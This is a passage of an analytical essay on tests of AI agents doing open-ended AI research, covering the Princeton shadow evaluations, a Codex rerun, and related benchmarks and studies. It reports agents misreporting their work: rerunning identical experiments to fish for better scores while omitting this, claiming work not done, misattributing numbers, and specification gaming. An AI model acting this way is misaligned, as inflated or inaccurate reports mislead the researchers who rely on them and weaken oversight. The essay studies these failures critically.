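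| TabPFN: originality | The test repeats earlier methods | The method is ready-made and mostly confirms what people expected |

The agents therefore had the right criticisms, but the AI reviews mixed the serious problems with many small ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. Africa listed seven weaknesses in the persona paper, while the agent's last review of it listed 20. Because both papers were bad, nobody can tell from these runs whether the AI reviewer would have recognized a good one.

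The agents responded to criticism diligently but unimaginatively. When a reviewer objected that the evidence didn't support a claim, they usually added a caveat or narrowed the claim instead of designing a stronger experiment or looking at the question in another way. Africa, who followed the persona run through a progress report, noticed that each time the agent gave up an idea, it moved on to a smaller and duller one. As a result, both papers had very thorough accounts of their limitations, which Nguyen praised as honest while giving the lowest possible grade.

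To backtrack, an agent only has to recognize that its current idea isn't working, even if it has no new one. Both agents backtracked on a small scale when they repeated experiments and corrected errors, but neither abandoned its project and started again. Either could have given the question to a subagent that knew nothing about the failed attempts. Both routinely used subagents for other jobs, but rarely to restart.

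Both agents also left most of their money unspent. The persona agent used $1,130 of its $3,000 in API credit and the TabPFN agent used $1,235, figures that Buntz (2026) also reported in *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. They used a larger share of their GPU allowances, $392 of $500 and $69 of $100 respectively. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer rejected the paper again.

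Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents have a poor sense of how much they can do in an hour. Models learn mostly from text by and about people, for whom seven hours is not long enough to rethink a paper, but an agent could read and edit the whole paper hundreds of times in that time. The explanation is plausible, but the runs did not test it. A later run with a different model and scaffold had the opposite problem and spent all its money in just over two days.

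The unspent money was more a symptom of the agents' failure than a cause of it. Ten more rounds of adding caveats would probably not have rescued the TabPFN paper. The team also doubts that even several more weeks would have led the agents to a positive result.

Instruction drift means that an agent follows its instructions less and less as a project goes on. The team had limited the papers to nine pages, but both ran onto a tenth, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review. Both abstracts were also too long. Each agent had a prepaid $60 review from refine.ink, the strongest of the outside reviewing tools, but the TabPFN agent never used it.

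A likely cause is compaction, in which the scaffold regularly replaces older material with a summary because a model can only take in a limited amount of text at once. An instruction from the first day can lose detail or disappear in the process. The agents had acknowledged the rules early on, which suggests they understood them at the time.

The team also counts the short exploration periods as broken instructions, but this example is less convincing. The team's own rule allowed a critic to end exploration early, and the critic approved this in both runs. At least part of the fault lies in the critic's decision to accept five hours of work instead of 48, which is closer to bad judgment than to forgetting a rule.

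Several of the five failure modes describe the same few decisions. When the TabPFN agent rejected its sixth idea and began to argue that no alarm was possible, it misjudged the evidence, failed to think of an alternative and did not backtrack. The five labels are useful for describing what happened, but they aren't five separate faults that developers would have to fix one by one.

### Creativity, reasoning or lock-in?

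The coauthors agree on most of what the agents did but not on why. The core team describes the problem as a lack of creativity and judgment. Some coauthors see bad reasoning instead, and others see epistemic lock-in, in which the agents got stuck on an early conclusion and could no longer make good use of evidence against it. The team also mentions myopia and functional fixedness, the tendency to see only the usual use of a tool or idea. Kirgis and colleagues chose the phrase "creative problem solving" because it describes what the task required without specifying which mechanism the agents lacked.

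Some of the evidence fits lock-in well. The agents had good ideas at the start, when they had no draft to defend, and their ideas got worse as the projects went on. The reviewing subagents, which saw only the finished paper, noticed flaws that the main agents failed to act on. But noticing a flaw is usually easier than finding a way around it, so the reviews don't show that a fresh agent would have done better research.

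The TabPFN paper is the main evidence of bad reasoning. It concluded that no signal can work because six did not, a logical error that an agent could avoid without creativity. The agent would then have written a more modest paper, but it still would not have found an alarm. In the persona run, the agent often reasoned soundly about its own negative results, and the larger problem was that it had nothing better to try.

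Researchers could try to separate these explanations by stopping an agent after its first ideas had failed and giving the question to a new agent, along with a short list of what had not worked. If the new agent found a promising approach, lock-in would be the better explanation. If it proposed the same six ideas or weaker versions of them, a lack of creativity would look more likely. The two main runs can't settle this, because each agent carried its early conclusions through to the end.

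## Could the design of the test explain the failures?

Kirgis and colleagues chose the agents' software scaffold, budget, deadline and graders, and different choices might have led to better papers or more lenient grading. They discuss most of these possibilities. They give good answers about the graders and the deadline and a partial one about the scaffold, but testing newer models and a larger sample will require further runs.

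### The scaffold

The bug in OpenClaw crashed the agents' sessions because OpenClaw's main loop conflicted with the cryptographic signatures Anthropic attaches to its models' reasoning. After the team's repair, each crash led to a restart. The agent got a short summary of the error and a pointer to its project files, but lost the context it had built up. This happened 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the persona run.

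Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the resets mattered much, because the two runs had very different numbers of them but produced similarly poor papers. Two runs on different questions are weak evidence, though, and the small differences between them suggest that the resets did matter. The TabPFN agent, with nearly three times as many resets, got the lower grade and was the one that never used its prepaid review. An agent that has just lost its context could easily forget an instruction to use it. The resets are less likely to explain the main mistakes, since the persona agent also gave up good ideas too early and had only five resets in six days.

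In *Nature*'s news report "AI isn't ready to research itself" (13 August 2026), Cong Lu, a coauthor of the papers on AI Scientist-v2 and the Darwin Gödel Machine, made the broader criticism that the system had too few guardrails. Some of the failures fit this criticism well. A short program could have rejected any draft that ran onto a tenth page. The software could also have blocked writing before hour 48, instead of letting another AI model waive the rule. AI Scientist-v2 builds more of the research process into its software. The software searches a branching tree of experiments, so the model doesn't have to decide for itself to go back and try another branch.

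A rule that supplies judgment is much harder to write. The TabPFN agent's critic twice made it keep exploring, but the agent spent the extra time on the same basic approach. The team had also tried to improve the scaffold before the main runs, partly by giving Claude Fable 5 the results and full logs of the first attempts and asking it to prevent the same failures. Fable 5 made broad changes based on a single example, and added and removed rules without addressing the main problems. This was one attempt by one model, so it is weak evidence of what a specialist like Lu could build.

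Kirgis and colleagues also argue that good open-source scaffolds perform about as well as others on long tasks, and that a similar OpenClaw agent had published an iPhone app. The app does show that OpenClaw can keep a project going for days. But in the Princeton group's own study of CORE-Bench, the same model scored 95% in one scaffold and 51% in another. In an early trial for the shadow evaluations, GPT-5.3 Codex couldn't use OpenClaw effectively. Before the runs, the team asked the twelve collaborators whether, if an agent failed to reach even moderate success, a stronger scaffold could have prevented the failure. Three said yes, eight said maybe and one said no.

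### The rerun in Codex

A commenter on the AI as Normal Technology post objected that many of the reported failures, such as poor budgeting and stopping too soon, might come from the whole system rather than the model. The authors agreed that a result applies to a model and scaffold together. They pointed to the code and prompts they had released, and to a second attempt at the TabPFN question with a different model in a different scaffold.

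This time the agent used GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, with the same time and API budgets. The reasoning setting was "ultra", which makes several agents work together. Nearly all of the original instructions were in a single file that the agent reread at every turn, which should reduce instruction drift. If the agent stopped while it still had time and money, another copy of GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the paper using the NeurIPS form, and the agent received the review and had to continue working.

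| | Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| API spending | $1,235 of $3,000 in six days | All $3,000 in just over two days |
| Search for ideas | Rejected six approaches within 14 hours | Tried different hypotheses for most of the run |
| Experiments | Too small | Too small |
| Data | Artificial changes until the last experiments | Included a dataset with a real change |
| Main finding | Negative | Negative |
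| AI self-reviews of drafts | All rejections | All rejections |
| Presentation | One page over the limit | Badly formatted figures and no appendices |
| Published expert review | 1 out of 6 | None |

Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the rerun reproduced nearly all of the failure modes. That describes the result fairly, but it is less accurate about how the agent got there. The OpenClaw agent dropped its ideas within hours and left most of its money unspent. The Codex agent kept trying new hypotheses and began a larger test of its best candidate only after most of its money was gone. It then had a few hundred dollars left for the paper, enough for a couple of drafts. Both agents managed their resources badly, but fixing them would require opposite changes.

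The Codex agent also spent its API budget about seven times as fast as the OpenClaw agent had. Kirgis and colleagues accept that running out of money partly explains why the Codex agent's experiments were small. A larger budget might therefore have helped in this run, unlike in the main ones.

The rerun rules out the simplest version of the scaffold objection, that the OpenClaw bug or some incompatibility with Opus 4.8 caused the failure. But it can't separate the model's effect from the scaffold's, because the team changed both at once. The team also spent less time adapting Codex than it had spent on OpenClaw, so it hasn't tested Lu's suggestion of a scaffold with much stricter controls. Nor has it rerun the persona question, on which the agent got the better grade, with a second model.

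### The model

Opus 4.8 did best in the team's trials of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but Anthropic already had a stronger model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released it in June 2026 and deliberately limited its usefulness for developing frontier language models. Willison (2026) quotes the system card, which gives examples of the affected work, including software for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), systems for training across many machines, and chip design. The model would still answer, but less effectively, and users could not see when the limits applied.

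Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic and that, after complaints, the company decided to make the limits visible. According to a company statement that Willison quotes, flagged requests would now go openly to Opus 4.8. Each flagged request in a test of Fable 5 on AI research could therefore have tested Opus 4.8 instead, the model the team had already used.

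Other testers had a similar problem with the model's separate safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable outcomes, evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. They had to report separate scores for the tasks Fable 5 did alone.

Neither question in the shadow evaluations was about pretraining or chips, so Fable 5 might have worked on both normally. But while the limits were invisible, nobody could have told whether a bad experiment came from a lack of ability or a safeguard. Kirgis and colleagues were trying to get access to Fable 5 or to Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted.

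The models could differ considerably. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier to 94% accuracy as fast as possible. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't improve on the best known solution, which took 1.98 seconds, so the evaluators let them start from an older one that took 2.59 seconds. As the title indicates, Fable 5 achieved the best result but also stood out for specification gaming, which means following a task's literal instructions while missing its purpose. But training time is easy to check, so the result doesn't show that Fable 5 has better judgment about research.

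The team ran Opus 4.8 one level below its maximum reasoning setting because agents often timed out at the maximum in trial runs. Turning reasoning on had improved the literature reviews and the writing, and Kirgis and colleagues tentatively expect that more reasoning would help further.

The results look even more dated now that newer models are out. In November, *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) compared systems including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The CRUX team planned further runs with newer models and more papers, but no results seem to have appeared by early December 2026. Until they do, the "can't yet" in the post's title applies only to agents from mid-2026.

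### The graders

The graders were coauthors of the study who had spent months answering the same questions themselves, and they knew that an AI system had written the papers. Stephan Rabanser, a member of the core team, also reviewed the agents' papers, according to the study's list of contributions. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the papers were bad enough for bias to make little difference, and they invite other experts to judge for themselves. But outsiders can judge only the persona paper, because the team withheld the TabPFN agent's paper, which got the lowest possible grade.

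Much of Viet Nguyen's review of the TabPFN paper consists of criticisms that a reviewer with different tastes and no stake in the question could also have made. Nguyen noticed that the main text and the appendix described different procedures for the recommended test. Nguyen also noted that the agent had written its own version of a published detector for comparison, although the original code was freely available.

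Other parts leave more room for bias. The review form asks what would change the reviewer's score. Nguyen, who requested experiments on more real data, answered "nothing here to be honest", unless the paper came up with a truly new detection method. That may be a reasonable standard, but it lets someone with a rival method decide what counts as new. The shadow evaluations also ended with the first review, whereas at a conference the agent could have answered the criticisms before the final decision.

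Partial blinding is possible even with expert graders. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists judged AI-written follow-ups to their own papers without knowing which of three agents had written each one. This prevents graders from favoring a particular agent, but not from being biased against AI in general.

More importantly, no grader in the shadow evaluations has reviewed a good paper under the same conditions. Both papers failed, so nobody knows how readily these graders would accept a sound answer that differed from their own. The team could add a competent human paper on the same question, in the same format, and hide who wrote each paper. The team couldn't use the original paper because its authors would recognize it.

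### Time, money and the required paper

The agents had just six days, while the human researchers spent months on their projects and used far more GPU time. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents had to answer only one question from each paper, with budgets that the original authors helped set. They add that neither agent in the main runs used up its resources and that the graders mainly criticized the agents' choice of experiments and data.

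This reply is strong for the main runs. On the first day, the TabPFN agent could have downloaded tables with real changes. The persona agent had enough unspent API credit to write much larger training sets, although it had less GPU money left to train on them.

The agents also had to submit a paper, with no option to report that they had found nothing. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that this may have pushed the agents toward papers about negative results. The rule could well have encouraged the TabPFN agent to overstate its case, because "no signal can work" sounds more like a finding than "six signals failed". But an honest report of failure would also have left the question unanswered, and the rule didn't prevent the agent from trying a seventh approach.

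The shadow evaluations had no human comparison, so it is still unclear how well people would have done. RE-Bench gave human experts the same tasks and time limits as the agents, and whether the experts or the agents did better depended on the number of hours. If skilled researchers who hadn't seen the original papers had also received a 2 after six days, we would learn little from the low grades about what agents in particular lack, whereas a 4 for the researchers would make the case against the agents much stronger.

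A human team would also produce the paper needed to check the graders. Two researchers working for a week would put in about 80 hours per question, which is reasonable given that the CRUX team spent more than 100 hours on the agents' logs. Using NeurIPS's reviews of the two original papers would take less work but would be a cruder check. If the conference's reviewers gave those papers a 3, for instance, a 4 would be a very demanding target for six days' work.

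### Two questions

The sample is the hardest weakness to argue away. If an agent has a probability *p* of getting at least a weak accept on any one question, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that it fails on both is

(1 − *p*)²

The collaborators' predictions show how much, or how little, two rejections should change anyone's mind:

| Predicted chance of a weak accept | Number of collaborators | Chance of two rejections if the prediction was right |
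|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | 2 | 81% or more |
| 20–30% | 5 | 49–64% |
| 40–60% | 4 | 16–36% |
| 95% | 1 | 0.25% |

The results are strong evidence against the most optimistic prediction but only weak evidence against the middle ones. A collaborator who predicted a 30% chance of success should have expected two rejections about half the time. An agent with a 5% chance would be rejected twice about 90% of the time, so the results are less than twice as likely at 5% as at 30%.

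Each question in the main shadow evaluations also had only one run, and the same agent might do better or worse on another attempt. In Koc's tests on everyday office tasks, GPT-6 Astra completed 75.1% of the tasks at least once in three tries but 48.8% on all three. The outcome therefore varied between attempts for about a quarter of the tasks, though some of that variation may have come from the AI judge. Research projects involve many more decisions than office tasks such as reconciling receipts, so their results may vary at least as much.

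Kirgis and colleagues point out that the failure modes were consistent across five runs, including the two early attempts without reasoning and the Codex rerun. The logs also contain far more information than two grades. A log that shows an agent giving up after six small experiments is a better reason to expect it to fail again than the rejection alone. But the five runs covered only two questions, both chosen to resemble work at a top conference. The team accepts that the findings might not apply to more incremental research, which requires less creativity and may make up a good part of what AI companies do.

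### The team's expectations

Members of the core team had publicly doubted that RSI was imminent before they designed the test, but most of their decisions during the runs helped the agents. They turned on reasoning, added prompts to encourage exploration, extended the deadline and let the agents rewrite unreadable drafts. If the team had wanted the agents to fail, it could have stopped after the first attempts, which were worse.

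Bias is more likely to have affected how the team read the logs. Kirgis and colleagues admit that they may have noticed failures more readily when they fit their expectations. They may have done so with the Codex rerun, where they count leaving money unspent and spending it too fast as the same failure. Coauthors with different views commented on the interpretation, but the core team led the log analysis and wrote the paper.

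Bringing "adversarial collaborators" into the core team, as proposed, would address this more directly. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and settle in advance what would count against each side. As a model, one reader of the post suggested a 2009 article by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who held opposing views on expert intuition. For shadow evaluations, a researcher who expects RSI soon could choose half of the questions and build a second scaffold. Before the runs, both sides could agree on what grade would count as success and what behavior in an agent's log would count as "poor judgment".

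## Do other tests of open-ended research agree?

Several other teams tested agents on research projects in the months after the August post. Most also found that agents fell well short, so the Princeton team's expectations and software are less likely to explain the poor papers. But agents in other tests misreported their work much more often than the Princeton team's did, and some newer results are hard to reconcile with a general lack of judgment or creativity.

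### Reinventing a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether an agent can come up with a machine-learning method as good as one that people recently published. For the first round, the Epoch team chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had never seen the SDPO paper, and the team cut off their internet access so they couldn't find it. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours, enough to run eight GPUs for more than two weeks, to try to beat a strong existing method.

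Owen and Bye measured how much of SDPO's improvement over the existing method each agent achieved. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35%, apparently by copying older techniques. But its method slowed training, and the share fell to 15% when the team compared scores after similar amounts of training time. Fable 5's method achieved none of the improvement.

Both agents claimed more than this. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. If luck varied a run's score with a standard deviation of one point (an invented figure), the best of ten identical runs would score about 1.5 points above the true average, even though the method hadn't improved. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up omitted its reruns.

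The training data of newer models probably included the SDPO paper, so the team used these models to test whether prior exposure to the answer would help. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning its source. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but stopped after several bad results. Even when given the paper's full text, Fable 5 did not match the original score.

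These failures don't fit neatly into the August post's division between measurable and open-ended work, because the agents fell short even though they had a score to raise and some started with a good idea. One likely reason is that each experiment took a lot of computing time and gave a noisy result, so the agents could not try thousands of small changes as they might when speeding up a program.

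The test is demanding because SDPO is a published success, and many human projects never produce one. It also covers only one paper, and Anthropic's restrictions on using Fable 5 for AI development may have hurt the model's performance. Owen and Bye say AI is "far from" automating AI research, but they also think recent models do much better on such a task than models from a year earlier would have.

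### Follow-ups to 15 scientific papers

*Into the Unknown* has a larger sample. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to 15 of their own papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. One follow-up was to find out how much hardware noise a quantum-computing method can tolerate before its results become useless. About half of the projects, including this one, were exploratory and had no single number to improve.

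The scientists also said what a good follow-up would have to establish. An AI model drafted detailed checklists from their answers, and the scientists made 112 edits. The agents received these conditions at the start, along with the original paper, its code and its data. They had internet access, powerful GPUs where a project needed them, and no time limit. If an agent stopped early, the team restarted it for up to five rounds. A hidden standard or a short deadline therefore can't explain the failures.

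Nine agents each wrote one paper for each project, 135 in all. GPT-6 Astra then graded every paper four times, and a paper passed a checklist item if it did so in at least three of the four gradings. No paper met all three requirements for success, which were to be honest, include all the required material and meet the scientist's conditions.

| Model | Integrity items passed | Other items passed | Papers that passed the whole integrity check |
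|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 84% | 11 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 80% | 4 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 75% | 6 of 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 67% | 71% | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60% | 67% | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | 60% | 0 of 15 |
| Kimi K3 | 57% | 53% | 0 of 15 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 52% | 0 of 15 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 44% | 0 of 15 |

The zero at the top level is partly due to all-or-nothing grading. If a checklist had 20 independent items and an agent had an 84% chance of passing each, it would pass all 20 only about 3% of the time. Some items also concern paperwork. The judge faulted 128 of the 135 papers for missing or inadequate files, such as a dated plan written before the experiments. It faulted 83 for missing a scientific target, so the other 52 failed for different reasons. When the team required only 90% of the items about the scientist's conditions,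 12 papers passed, four of them by GPT-6 Astra.

Nobody has carried out these follow-ups before, so no human paper shows how often a competent scientist would satisfy every item. Ahmed and colleagues' natural-science tests do have human papers for comparison, but an agent with web access might find them. GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the top scorer. Most of the projects were in the physical sciences, so they are only indirect evidence about AI research.

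The team read the records of 64 submissions and found that in 58 of them the agent had checked its own work too leniently. In one case, Fable 5 planned to test four mathematical functions at two sizes but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to check for missing experiments against the faulty schedule instead of the plan. The program reported that all 41 runs were complete, and the agent relied on it in later reviews.

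In 34 of the 64 submissions, the agent recognized that it had not met a requirement but documented the problem instead of fixing it, much as the agents in the shadow evaluations did. GPT-5.6 Sol's new method beat the existing one on part of a dataset but did worse on the full dataset and on three other materials. After many attempts to improve the method, the agent wrote the paper around these results. More time might not have helped, because an agent's longer runs scored no better than its shorter ones.

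### Were the agents dishonest?

The judge in *Into the Unknown* failed 114 of the 135 papers on integrity, whereas Kirgis and colleagues found no misrepresentation by the main agents in the shadow evaluations. A difference between models can't explain this, because Claude Opus 4.8 wrote both papers in the main shadow evaluations, and all 15 of its papers in *Into the Unknown* failed the integrity check.

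The two teams had different standards. The Princeton team looked for agents that hid or distorted evidence to make a result look more impressive. In *Into the Unknown*, a paper could fail because its text didn't match its code, even if the mismatch was innocent. The judge found mismatches in all 15 of Opus 4.8's papers but flagged only three for misleading comparisons or conclusions.

It also found that nine of the 15 claimed work that the agent had not done, which is harder to excuse. Even so, if Opus 4.8 does this in 60% of its papers, two papers in a row will be free of it

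(1 − 0.6)² = 0.16

or 16% of the time. The clean result in the shadow evaluations could be partly luck, although the agents there also had instructions to check their subagents' work.

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) traced 256 numerical claims from 18 of these papers back to the agents' files by hand. About four-fifths of the unsupported numbers were in the files, but they came from a different experiment, measure or run than the paper said. Outright cheating, such as typing in a result and presenting it as computed, was very rare.

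Such errors suggest poor bookkeeping more than invention, but they mislead readers just as much and are harder to catch. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that a check that only searched an agent's files for each reported number would accept 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers. They also had a second AI judge regrade 30 papers, and it passed twice as many as GPT-6 Astra had. If that ratio held for all 135 papers, about 93 would still fail. The exact count of 114 failures is therefore less certain than the finding that most of the papers were unreliable.

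The reruns in InnovationEval look worse, because the agents noted in their own records that the practice would inflate their scores. This is the kind of selective reporting that collaborators had wrongly predicted in the shadow evaluations.

### Everyday research work

Epoch has also tested models on its own staff's work, including planning research projects and designing graphics. These tests covered newer models than the shadow evaluations did. Staff graded the results by hand, to the standard they would expect from a colleague. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with average scores of 65%.

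In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models had met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two scored about the same on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. The index evidently doesn't capture something that matters in this work. On the research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They did best at analyzing a data center, where two Claude models reached the level Epoch would expect from a contractor.

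Epoch studies AI instead of building it, so these tasks are a rough guide to work inside an AI company. Some of the tasks are much smaller than a research project. A model that scores 82% without meeting the standard on any task can still be useful to a person who finishes the work.

A newer benchmark by the company Synthetic Sciences comes closer to AI research. It gives agents 12 hours and H100 GPUs for each of 25 machine-learning problems, and they must design their own experiments and measures. All five models tested fell short of the target, according to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026).

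### A test on which a model beat the experts

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests only how well a model designs experiments and draws conclusions from them. The model decides what to try, and a separate coding agent, the same one for every model, runs the experiments and reports back. The eight tasks are meant to represent work at leading AI companies, with a limit of 40 GPU-hours or 120 hours of elapsed time. At least two human experts attempted each task, and the best attempt served as the baseline.

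The main result is a compute multiplier, which is the experimental compute an expert needed to reach a given score divided by the compute the model needed. Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier was 2.3, so it needed about 43% as much compute as the expert. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the lead could be slight. The model's runs cost, on average, about one-thirtieth as much as the experts'.

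This is strong evidence that agents can choose sensible experiments. The result may differ from the shadow evaluations partly because Opus 5.5 is newer than Opus 4.8. But Opus 5.5 also attempted all 15 projects in *Into the Unknown* and didn't meet all the conditions on any of them. Its skill at picking the next experiment, on a fixed problem with a score and a reliable coder, evidently wasn't enough to complete a whole project.

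The pace of improvement depends on the measure. Sherburn found that the compute multiplier of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final performance showed no break from its trend of doubling about every 14.6 months. A forecaster could use the same experiment to argue for either very fast or fairly steady progress.

### METR's time horizons

METR's November report contains the best-known evidence of rapid progress. To calculate a time horizon, METR measures how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. In a simple version, the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* hours is

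1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *h* is the time horizon and *b* controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one-half. The horizon is a measure of difficulty in human hours, and the model itself may need much less time.

Kinniment and colleagues report that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing about tenfold per year. On a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, public models have horizons of up to 27 hours. If *b* were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 6.75 hours.

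The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than their lengths. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, warned in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR had few very long tasks and had often estimated how long people would need for them. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, Cotra had guessed that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026.

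*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data, allowing for more uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but consistent errors in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

A doubling of the time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

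These horizons apply mostly to work that a program can check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that estimates based on METR's trend, at an 80% success rate, were 33 times OpenAI's figure for work inside the company and 41 times Google's. Naam converted scores on Epoch's benchmark index into time horizons, which adds another source of error, but the conversion alone is unlikely to explain such large gaps. OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

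METR also tried tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers graded the designs and found none of them useful. However, Newsroom America also reports that Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on this task, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Presumably a design can meet METR's minimum standard without being useful. Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

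METR's results on judgment tasks are broadly consistent with the August post. They are also some evidence against expecting models to stay weak at such tasks, because models have improved a lot at a task with no automatic score. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks without automatic scores to remain hard to establish.

### Does mathematics refute the creativity argument?

Results in mathematics are harder to reconcile with a general lack of creativity. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, containing solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

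In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Scott Aaronson discussed in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas are the same except that the determinant subtracts some terms that the permanent adds. Computers can calculate the determinant efficiently, but the new proofs show that no comparably short sequence of additions and multiplications can produce the permanent.

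An AI system that solves a problem after mathematicians have failed for more than 40 years must find ideas they missed. It also has to choose intermediate steps and abandon dead ends, and an unfinished proof has no score to guide those choices. So the results count against the strong claim that AI can only improve a known score through small changes.

The mathematical results are consistent with the August post's narrower claim about work whose success is hard to verify. People had already stated the problems, and everyone agreed on what would count as a solution. The program Lean can also check a proof step by step if someone writes it in the right form. Both proofs of VP ≠ VNP have Lean versions, and the Xena Project reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of OpenAI's October papers have checkable code.

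Reliable checking also makes a low success rate acceptable. OpenAI's model made reportable progress on roughly 9% of the problems it attempted, which yielded hundreds of new results. If an agent produced 4,000 papers on language-model personas and 9% were good, researchers would have to read the papers and repeat experiments to find the good ones, which could easily take more effort than the results were worth.

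The comparison with InnovationEval suggests that a measure of success is not enough by itself. A proof checker returns the same result every time and takes little compute, whereas a training experiment can take days and leave an agent unsure whether its idea worked or the result was luck. Much of AI research is closer to the training experiment, even when researchers agree on which score to raise.

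## Could the missing skills be trained soon?

One reader of the August post pointed out that the "yet" in its title implies agents will eventually do open-ended research, and asked for the reasoning behind that view. AI as Normal Technology gives no date and treats the speed of improvement as something to measure. In the paper, Kirgis and colleagues describe one way agents could gain this ability quickly. If a model could reliably judge the quality of AI research, developers could use its judgments to train other models to do that research.

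### Turning a judge into a reward

A system has a *generator-verifier gap* when it is better at judging work than at producing it. Many people can tell that a joke isn't funny without being able to write a better one. Kirgis and colleagues think their results suggest such a gap, because the agents' reviewing subagents noticed serious flaws that the agents could not fix.

Developers could exploit the gap through reinforcement learning. An agent would write several papers on the same question, the judge would score them, and training would reinforce whatever the agent did in the better ones. Developers wouldn't have to define good research in advance, because the judge's scores would guide the training. They could then optimize open-ended research as they do the speed of a program.

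Agents can already do a lot when their work can be scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner found that agents significantly reduced ten kinds of bad behavior in models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), by proposing new training methods and data. Public benchmarks already measured these failures, so the agents could see which methods worked.

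Using whole papers as the training task would be slow but not especially expensive. The two main shadow evaluations cost about $1,500 and $1,300 in model fees and GPU time, so a thousand similar attempts would cost roughly $1.4 million, which a large AI company could easily afford. But each attempt took six days, so fifty consecutive rounds of training would take about ten months. Developers might therefore start with a shorter task, such as choosing the better of two research proposals.

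### Can AI reviewers tell good papers from bad ones?

The agents' own reviewers rejected every draft, often for the same reasons as the human experts. Before the runs, half of the surveyed collaborators had thought the agents could review their own work productively. Several had predicted that the reviews would focus too much on details and fail to assess whether the work was new. Details did crowd out the main points, but the last review of the TabPFN paper also questioned its originality.

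These AI reviews were more lenient than the human ones, but that may matter little for training. If a judge adds one point to every paper's score, the best paper still ranks first, and training can work as before. A worse problem is that the reviews didn't separate serious flaws from minor ones, because an agent could then raise its score by tidying up the notation while leaving an invalid conclusion in place.

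The runs also included no good paper for comparison, so they don't establish whether the reviewers were judging quality at all. A program that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts. If a developer had used the ten identical scores of 4 for the TabPFN drafts as rewards, training would not have favored the last draft over the first. The identical scores may have been fair, since the revisions mostly added caveats, but a reviewer that couldn't tell the drafts apart would also have produced them.

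The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, by contrast, gave early drafts of both papers favorable reviews. An agent trained to get such reviews from it might have learned to write papers that experts reject.

The human persona paper is now public, so anyone could give it to a reviewing subagent like the one the agents used. If the paper also scored 4, the reviewer would look much less useful. A high score would be encouraging, though one good paper is a very small sample.

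### Judging research proposals

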